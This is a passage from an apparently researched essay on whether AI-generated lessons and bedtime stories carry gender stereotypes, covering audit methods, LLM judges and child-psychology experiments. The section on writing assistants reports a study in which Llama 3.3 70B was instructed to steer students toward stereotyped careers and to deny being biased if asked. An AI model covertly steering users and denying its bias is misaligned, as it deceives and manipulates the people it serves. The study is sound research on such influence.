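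The method depends heavily on its lists. With a list of career words, it will miss that girls' hair gets more attention, and it has no names to test for a group that never appears in the lessons. Another problem is that the embeddings come from a model trained on human writing, so the model may place "Sarah" closer to "family" than to "engine" regardless of how the worksheet describes her.

### A second model as judge

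A language model can label thousands of stories, for example by which character takes the lead. How well its labels match people's depends on the question. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a model classified answers as favouring one of two groups or treating them equally, and agreed with a human annotator on 711 of 720. In three of their tasks, Kumar and colleagues found that their model's labels matched people's about as well as people's labels matched each other.

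Model judges do worse when the difference lies in how a story portrays its characters. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compared two judging models with the majority verdict of four people on 100 narratives. The models matched the majority 82 to 86 percent of the time on which character had higher status, but only about 69 percent of the time on who the main character was. Muthukumarana and colleagues had a model compare the same 50 pairs of bedtime stories as their human reviewers. Its agreement with the reviewers was between 0.18 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers agreed well with each other, so the differences were clear enough for people to judge.

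In the OpenAI study, the judge's agreement with people also varied by group. Its ratings of harmful gender stereotypes had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ratings, compared with only 0.34 for stereotypes about users with Hispanic names.

A larger batch of stories can compensate for a judge's random mistakes. Suppose a judge correctly identifies which of two characters leads 80 percent of the time, with errors equally likely in either direction. The measured gap between girls and boys will then be 60 percent of the real one, so the auditor needs nearly three times as many stories to detect it. But if the judge tends to describe the same behaviour as "assertive" in a boy and "bossy" in a girl, more stories only make the wrong answer look more certain.

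One remedy is to hide the characters' gender from the judge. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones, and the judge's overall findings hardly changed. A judge model from a different company produced a similar overall pattern, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.81. These checks suggest that the judgments are consistent, but two models that learned from similar writing may overlook the same stereotypes.

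*EduFair-Bench* (2026) uses a judge to score an AI tutor's teaching one reply at a time, with instructions to ignore the student's background. The average scores for different groups of students then show whether some groups get worse teaching. The judge therefore has to score replies consistently, but it doesn't need to recognise stereotypes. The researchers checked the judge against three people on 180 replies.

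### Who sees enough texts

Teachers could do some of this themselves. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* notes that they often lack the time, tools or training to assess AI output, and proposes that communities share the work. Sharing would also help them collect enough texts. If 15 teachers each saved two worksheets, they would have the 30 needed to find an uneven division of repairs. A school district could collect thousands and look for smaller differences, though it would have to protect students' privacy.

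A family that uses a story maker can't make this comparison, but the company that runs the app can, because it can see every family's stories or generate as many as it likes. Companies can also run comparisons that outsiders usually can't. Eloundou and colleagues compared four OpenAI models before and after the last stage of training and found that harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times rarer afterwards. So training can reduce some of these biases when somebody measures them, although the study's judge assessed stereotypes that were recognisable in a pair of answers, which are easier to detect than a small shift in vocabulary.

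Human writing also has patterns that readers can't see on any single page, and some of them are harder to investigate than those in generated text. A researcher can quickly have a language model write the same chapter 470 times for boys and 470 times for girls, which nobody could ask of a textbook author. Generated materials may therefore be unusually easy to audit, even if their readers don't notice the patterns.

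An audit helps only if others can check it. OpenAI could not publish its users' messages, but it published its method and the instructions that gave ChatGPT the user's name, so outsiders can repeat the test with public prompts. Common Sense Media (2025) recommends that schools not use AI for behaviour plans, while Google and MagicSchool say they could not find the bias. If all three published their prompts, the names they used and the number of plans containing each recommendation, schools could see whether the results conflict.

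## Whether unnoticed stereotypes influence young learners

An audit can show that a chatbot describes sons and daughters differently, but not that this changes what children believe. The fourth premise is that it does, even when nobody notices the stereotypes. This premise combines three claims: subtle cues affect children, they affect readers who don't notice them, and generated lessons and stories have these effects. Psychologists have tested the first claim with statements, stories and pictures that people wrote or chose. Most of the evidence about unnoticed cues and about text from language models comes from adults.

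### Statements about whole groups

Generics such as "Girls love stickers" suit experiments because a researcher can turn one into a statement about a single child without changing anything else. In *Cultural transmission of social essentialism* (2012), Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek did this with Zarpies, an invented group whose members varied in race, age and sex. Four-year-olds and adults heard either generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", or statements about one Zarpie at a time. Those who heard generics were more likely to think of Zarpies as a distinct kind of person, with traits that come from being a Zarpie. The participants had never heard of Zarpies before, so earlier books or conversations can't explain the difference.

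The researchers also gave some parents the idea that Zarpies were a distinct kind of person. Those parents then used more generics when they talked about Zarpies with their children. Both results support Beukeboom and Burgers' account of how stereotypes spread.

Generic statements about a group can also affect how well children do at a task. *Who is good at this game?* (2012), by Andrei Cimpian and colleagues, tested statements that linked success at an unfamiliar game to a social group. New America's *How Messages about Gender and Ability May Affect Young Children* describes an experiment in which 144 children aged four to seven looked at pictures of three-dimensional blocks from different angles. *Language about ability, mindset, and motivation and performance* (2017), a Learning Scientists post by someone who worked on the research, gives "Boys are really good at the shape game!" as a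 typical generic statement. Such statements lowered children's motivation and performance, but statements about a single child did not.

The children did worse whether or not they belonged to the group in the statement, according to the Illinois News Bureau. The researchers think this is because the generic statement makes success seem to depend on a fixed talent. A child who believes this and gets stuck has little reason to keep trying, even if the statement was about children like her.

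"Boys are really good at the shape game!" is about as overt as the opening of the bicycle exercise, but many teachers would keep "Girls are great at this puzzle!" If the result holds, that sentence could harm girls even though it praises them.

Outside the laboratory, *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping* (Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes, 2026) recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their three- to five-year-old children. Parents' generics, or general statements about girls or boys as a group, predicted how strongly their children stereotyped girls and boys, even when the generics were neutral or contradicted a stereotype. The researchers suggest that "That girl is great at soccer!" may work better than "Girls are good at soccer too!"

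The recordings can't show that the generics caused the stereotypes. Parents who often generalise about boys and girls may also buy different toys for them, and a child who is already preoccupied with the difference may prompt a parent to make such remarks. The Zarpie experiments make a causal effect plausible, but they don't show how much of the pattern in these families is due to that effect.

### How a sentence about equality can teach a stereotype

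"Girls are just as good as boys at maths" is a sentence that a careful teacher might write to oppose a stereotype, and so might a chatbot that had instructions to be inclusive. A child can still conclude from it that boys are better. Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, explain the inference roughly as follows:

1. The sentence measures girls against boys, which makes boys the standard. For the same reason, "Zebras are like horses" sounds more natural than "Horses are like zebras", because horses are the more typical animal.
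2. The standard for an ability is usually somebody with a reputation for it. In an example from The Psychologist, a reader who learns that Molly's cake is as good as Jessica's will probably infer that Jessica's is the one to match.
3. The easiest explanation for such a reputation is natural talent.
4. If girls do equally well with less talent, they must be working harder.

A child who has never heard that boys are better at maths could follow all four steps. The sentence is true and well meant, but its word order implies the stereotype.

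Chestnut and Markman first tested this on adults. They gave 640 Americans either no text or a short summary of real research that had found no gender difference in maths. The summaries differed only in how they expressed equality. Participants then said which gender was naturally better at maths, or which had to work harder to be good at it. Another 640 people did the same for verbal ability, where the usual stereotype favours girls.

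| What participants read | Maths: favoured boys | Verbal ability: favoured girls |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 67% | 80% |
| Girls do as well as boys | 71% | 62% |
| Boys do as well as girls | 32% | 86% |
| Girls and boys do equally well | 52% | 63% |
| Boys and girls do equally well | 53% | 70% |

"Favoured" means that the participant credited that gender with more talent or said that it needed less effort. Evidence of equality did not reduce the maths stereotype when the summary used boys as the standard. Chestnut and Markman say that such wording can backfire, but the rise from 67 to 71 percent could easily be due to chance, so this experiment does not clearly show that the wording strengthened the stereotype.

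The method probably makes the beliefs look stronger than they were. Participants had to choose a gender, so someone who saw no difference had to guess and might have followed the slightest hint. They also rated their confidence. On a scale from −100 (certain about girls) to 100 (certain about boys), the average without any text was only about 14. It moved to 16 when the text used boys as the standard and to −21 when it used girls. The wording shifted weak opinions, and participants may partly have repeated what they thought the writer believed.

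Children, like adults, can infer a gender difference from a statement that girls and boys are equally good at something. In *Just as good* (2021), Chestnut, Zhang and Markman tested 337 children aged seven to eleven and 288 adults, using statements like "Girls are as good as boys at trewting". The activities either had no stereotype, such as snapping, or were made up, such as trewting. Both groups concluded that the gender used as the standard, boys in this example, had more natural skill. Since nobody can have a prior opinion about trewting, participants must have inferred the difference from the sentence.

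The effect on children is modest. Qian, Goldin-Meadow and Bian (2025), in *Gesture counteracts gender stereotypes conveyed through subtle linguistic cues*, showed 160 children aged eight to eleven videos of an actress who said, for example, that girls are as good as boys at "yuzzing". The 80 children who saw her keep her hands still favoured the group used as the standard of comparison (boys, in this example) in 61 percent of their answers, about a third of a standard deviation above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Each child answered four such questions, so the wording changed less than half an answer per child on average.

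When the actress held both palms at the same height as she spoke, the figure was 45 percent, which is not reliably different from chance. In a second experiment with another 160 children, it was 72 percent when she raised one hand higher for the standard group and 48 percent when she held her hands level. The cue is not very powerful if a small gesture can cancel it, but a printed worksheet can't supply that gesture. A teacher who reads the sentence aloud might weaken its effect or strengthen it without meaning to.

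### Pictures of scientists and scores on tests

Pictures can contain gender cues even when the text doesn't mention girls or boys. World Science's *Mostly-male book images may reduce girls' science scores* (2011) describes an experiment in which Good, Woodzicka and Wingfield gave 81 young high-school students a chemistry lesson and then a comprehension test. The text was the same for everyone, but the photographs showed only male scientists, only female scientists, or equal numbers of both. Boys scored higher than girls with the male pictures, girls scored higher with the female pictures, and the gap disappeared with the mixed ones.

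This result would be important if it were reliable, because changing the photographs in a lesson is easy. But the experiment was small. Its 81 students were divided among three lessons and two genders, which left 13 or 14 in each group. With groups that small, the chance of detecting a difference between two of them reaches 80 percent only if the difference is larger than one standard deviation, and few effects in education are that large. When a small experiment does detect an effect, the estimate tends to be too high.

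The experiment is based on the idea of stereotype threat, the fear of being judged by a negative stereotype about one's group. According to the theory, a girl who thinks about the stereotype during a maths test becomes anxious or distracted and does worse. The theory attracted much research because schools could in principle raise girls' scores by removing reminders of the stereotype.

In *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) describe mixed results among schoolgirls. An earlier analysis by two of them put the average effect at 0.22 standard deviations, but individual results ranged from a large effect in the predicted direction to a medium one in the opposite direction. One American study found an effect at ages five to seven and eleven to thirteen but not in between. Flore's thesis, *Stereotype threat and differential item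 functioning*, says that selective publishing seems to have distorted the average somewhat, since experiments that find no effect are less likely to appear in journals.

Flore and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment, with 2,064 Dutch pupils aged 13 and 14 in 86 classrooms. They fixed their methods in advance, and the journal agreed to publish the results whatever they were. Some pupils got a message invoking the stereotype about girls and maths, and others got one contradicting it. The researchers chose conditions in which the theory predicts a strong effect, including high-achieving pupils and mixed-sex classes.

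Girls who got the stereotyped message scored only 0.05 standard deviations lower than girls who didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce. The data were about 28 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The theory also predicts harm to girls who care more about maths, feel more anxious about it or identify more strongly with their gender, but the message didn't harm these girls either.

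The sizes of the two experiments explain why the Dutch result deserves more weight than the one with the photographs. Using the same 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power as for the bedtime stories, the number of girls needed in each group to detect an effect of 0.22 is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.22² ≈ 324

The photograph experiment had about 14. Its result could still be right, because pictures of scientists differ from an explicit message, but the experiment alone isn't enough evidence to justify redesigning a textbook.

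Research on adults supports the same conclusion. For Stoevenbelt and colleagues' *Registered Replication Report*, several laboratories repeated a well-known 2005 experiment on women's maths scores. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the 2026 results, calls the replication the most rigorous test of the effect so far and notes that the predicted difference between women and men did not appear.

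Murphy defends the theory in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, arguing that the threat depends on the stereotypes of a particular time and place. A forthcoming analysis suggests that stereotypes about women's maths ability have become less negative, whereas the effect of stereotypes about Black people's intelligence has not declined in the same way. Less negative maths stereotypes would leave experiments a smaller effect to detect, which could explain some of the recent failures. But two-thirds of Chestnut and Markman's participants still favoured boys in 2018, though without much confidence, so the maths stereotype had not disappeared when Flore and colleagues published their result.

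These failures are evidence against claims that a stereotyped worksheet will lower a girl's score on the next test. They are weaker evidence about whether worksheets teach stereotypes, because a girl can do as well as ever on a test and still conclude, from years of exercises, that engineering is for boys. The experiments with Zarpies and trewting measured beliefs of this kind and don't depend on stereotype threat. Cimpian's result does concern performance, but it involves a different mechanism, since children did worse even when the statement favoured their own group.

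### Effects that last longer than an afternoon

Stories can also change how strongly children associate maths with boys. In one experiment, brief stories linking maths with boys strengthened this automatic association above its baseline level. Children who heard stories linking maths with girls no longer showed a reliable association. This suggests that counter-stereotypical stories can help, but if a few minutes of reading can change the association, later books may reverse the effect.

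Most of these experiments tested children right after the cue. Qian and colleagues, for example, asked about yuzzing as soon as each video ended, and say that research is still needed on how long the gesture's benefit lasts outside the laboratory. An immediate answer shows that a child understood what a sentence implied, but not that the child will remember it a month later or choose a different hobby because of it.

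The best evidence of lasting effects comes from *Maladaptive but malleable*, which reports three studies of 872 children in total, aged four and five and mostly in the United States. One study tested children at a single point in time, and the other two followed them for longer. The paper examines language that presents scientists as a special kind of person, such as "Today we're going to be scientists" rather than "Today we're going to do science."

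Neither sentence mentions girls or boys, and hardly any teacher would object to either, but the wording that emphasised identity contributed to stereotypes about gender and science, particularly among girls. Subtle changes to the wording weakened these stereotypes, and the effect lasted. A child who learns that scientists are a special kind of person presumably works out what kind from the scientists she has seen, most of whom may be men.

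Of all this research, these studies come closest to testing the cues in the fourth premise, because the children were young, the wording was ordinary and the effect lasted. The studies also show that a cue can support a stereotype without containing one, so a search for stereotyped phrases would miss such a cue.

### Whether a cue works better when nobody notices it

People can judge a sentence to be fair even though it influences others like them. Chestnut and Markman asked another 384 adults whether a single sentence was biased against the gender it mentioned first, on a scale from −100 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely yes). "Girls do not do as well as boys at math" and its reverse averaged 55. Sentences of the form "Girls do just as well as boys at math" averaged −44, so readers generally saw them as unbiased, even though the question had alerted them to possible bias. "Girls and boys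 do equally well at math" and its reverse were rated somewhat less biased, at −71.

That experiment measured recognition and influence in different people. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, measured both in the same people. They gave 597 American adults the maths summary, asked which gender was naturally better, and then asked which part of the summary had influenced the answer most. About 71 percent of participants cited a sentence comparing girls and boys. The table shows how many people in each group thought boys were naturally better:

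| Cited the comparison as influential | After "girls do as well as boys" | After "boys do as well as girls" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 77% | 35% | 42 points |
| Yes | 51% | 29% | 22 points |

The wording affected people who didn't mention it roughly twice as much as those who did. This supports the fourth premise and suggests that noticing a cue gives partial protection.

However, the researchers didn't control who noticed the wording. In earlier research by some of the same psychologists, people who cited the comparison were more often women and politically liberal, so they may already have been more inclined to reject the stereotype. A participant could also cite "girls do just as well as boys" without spotting its bias, simply because it was the main finding. A better test would be to tell a random half of the participants about the hidden implication and compare the two halves.

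Another part of the research raises doubts about whether these stereotypes go unnoticed. Participants solved puzzles about two invented peoples, the Balurians and the Arigans. In one example, a journalist secretly believes that Arigans are better runners but has to report that both peoples ran equally well. He would probably write that Balurians are just as good as Arigans, which makes Arigans the standard. People who were better at such puzzles were more likely to follow the wording in the maths task. Those who favoured the standard group in that task had solved 80 percent of the puzzles on average, compared with 70 percent for the others.

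This cue works best on readers who understand the implication but don't question it, and less well on readers who miss it. A six-year-old who takes "girls are as good as boys" literally may be mostly unaffected, while an older child who understands the implication but hasn't learned to be suspicious of it may be more influenced. This age difference is a guess, since all 1,593 participants in the experiments were adults.

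Knowing a stereotype also seems to help people resist it. When Holmes and colleagues replaced girls and boys with children from Montana and Wyoming, about whom there is no maths stereotype, people who cited the comparison were about as affected as everyone else, apparently because they had no known stereotype to resist. Young children encountering a stereotype for the first time may be in a similar position. Unlike an adult, a child who hasn't heard the old prejudice about girls and maths can't recognise it behind the sentence "girls are as good as boys at maths".

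### Writing with a biased assistant

Language models let researchers test this kind of influence with text that isn't written in advance. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 123 university students each wrote a career plan for one person, so none of them saw how the plan would have looked for someone of the other gender. The students were 23 years old on average, and most were in their final year. Those with an assistant had to send it at least three messages.

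The assistant was Llama 3.3 70B. The biased instructions described men as naturally driven and suited to leadership, and women as naturally warm and suited to collaborative roles. They also told it to recommend stereotyped jobs and deny being biased if a student asked.

A program then labelled every sentence of the finished plans as agentic or communal. The agency score is the share of agentic sentences, and the agency gap is the average score for men minus the average for women. A career counted as stereotyped if more than 60 percent of American workers in it shared the gender of the person in the plan.

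| Help with writing | Agency, men | Agency, women | Agency gap | Stereotyped careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |
| No assistant | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |

Students who used the biased assistant recommended a job held mostly by women in 70 percent of their plans for women, compared with 15 percent for students who used the neutral assistant.

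The figures don't establish that the neutral assistant was better than no assistant. The two groups did not differ significantly in career choices (p = 0.66) or in how much agency they gave women. Students with the neutral assistant also recommended male-dominated jobs for about 60 percent of the women and 62 percent of the men. The measure counts a woman in such a job as free of stereotypes, so recommending male-dominated jobs for everyone would produce a good score.

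None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions. Hossain and colleagues take this as a sign that students can "unknowingly internalize gender stereotypes". The result is weaker evidence than it seems because the question was optional and asked for a written answer. A student who noticed something but skipped the question to leave sooner would also count as having noticed nothing.

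The students knew that the assistant had influenced them. On a scale where 4 means "quite a bit" and 5 means "extensively", those with the biased assistant rated its influence on their writing at 3.90, and those with the neutral one at 4.07. They apparently missed the direction of this influence, which is understandable, because a student who reads that Sarah might enjoy human resources can't tell what the assistant would have suggested to James. The stereotype is overt in the instructions, but to a student it is mostly a pattern across texts.

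The experiment also measured only the students' essays, so it doesn't show whether their beliefs changed. A student who tidies up a stereotyped plan drafted by the assistant can hand in a stereotyped essay without having changed her mind about women. To find out whether she had, researchers would need to ask her afterwards about men and women who weren't in the plan.

Above all, the bias was far stronger than any that an ordinary chatbot has shown on this measure. When the researchers had the model write 800 plans by itself with the biased instructions, the agency gap was 0.343. With the neutral instructions, which explicitly told the model not to be biased, the gap was 0.019. Most teachers use a chatbot that has not been instructed either to stereotype or to avoid stereotyping.

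A rough calculation suggests that a milder influence would be hard to detect. With biased rather than neutral instructions, the gap in the model's own plans was 0.324 larger and the gap in the students' plans was 0.210 larger, or about two-thirds as much. If an ordinary chatbot had a gap of 0.02 and passed it on at the same rate, the students' gap would be about 0.013. Detecting that gap would take roughly 1,900 essays about men and 1,900 about women, assuming the essays varied as much as those by students with the neutral assistant. The experiment had about 20 of each per condition.

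Hossain and colleagues summarise three other experiments with writing assistants. In one, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) measured attitudes as well as writing. Biased autocomplete suggestions moved people's views on societal issues towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of it. This is the clearest evidence that generated text can change what people think without their knowledge, though it concerns opinions on public issues rather than beliefs about girls and boys.

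Baumler and Daumé (2026) studied stories that people wrote with predictive text. Stereotyped suggestions made the stories more stereotyped, but suggestions that went against stereotypes didn't remove the writers' own. A model may therefore reinforce a stereotype more easily than it undoes one. Replacing a biased assistant with a better one also won't make the finished story free of stereotypes, because some come from the writer.

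Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) found no such transfer among students who wrote peer reviews in German with an assistant. According to Hossain and colleagues, this is probably because the assistant's suggestions had no measurable gender bias. The result is encouraging for ordinary use. It is consistent with the simpler explanation that generated material can be less stereotyped and, when it is, does no hidden harm, at least in tasks such as peer review, where gender is seldom relevant.

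### From adult writers to children listening to stories

These experiments with writing assistants all studied people who were writing, and none involved children. Writers who accept a suggestion make it part of their own argument, which may influence them more than reading it would. Children who listen to a bedtime story aren't building an argument from it, but they have less knowledge to resist it with and may ask to hear it many times. It is an open question which of these differences matters more.

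The research on generated bedtime stories and Scratch tutorials measured the texts, so concluding that they influence children requires combining it with psychological experiments. Those experiments mostly tested statements about groups, such as "Boys are really good at the shape game!", while the audits of generated stories mostly found differences in how often certain words or characters appear. A child can learn something from a single sentence about boys, but she would have to pick up a slight difference in vocabulary from hundreds of stories, and the experiments don't show whether children do this.

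Small differences, such as the extra words about warmth in bedtime stories for daughters, could add up over hundreds of evenings, but so far this is an assumption. A girl also picks up messages from her parents, teachers, friends and favourite programmes. If those messages repeat the stereotype, the stories may add almost nothing to it, and if they contradict it, the stories may not be enough to outweigh them.

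A trial could test directly whether unnoticed stereotypes influence children. Researchers could give some families ordinary generated stories and others the same stories with the roles and wording balanced, so that no child gets a story that is more stereotyped than usual. A third group with human-written picture books would show whether switching to generated stories strengthens or weakens children's stereotypes. After several months, the researchers would ask all the children about boys and girls in general, including about activities not in the stories.

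Detecting an effect of 0.22 standard deviations would take about 324 children in each group. In schools it would take more, because classmates share a teacher and tend to give similar answers. The usual correction multiplies the number of children by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of a class and ρ measures how alike classmates are, from 0 to 1. With classes of 25 and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.2, which means about 713 children, or 29 classes, in each group. If the effect were only 0.05, the trial would need nearly 6,300 children in each group even before this correction.
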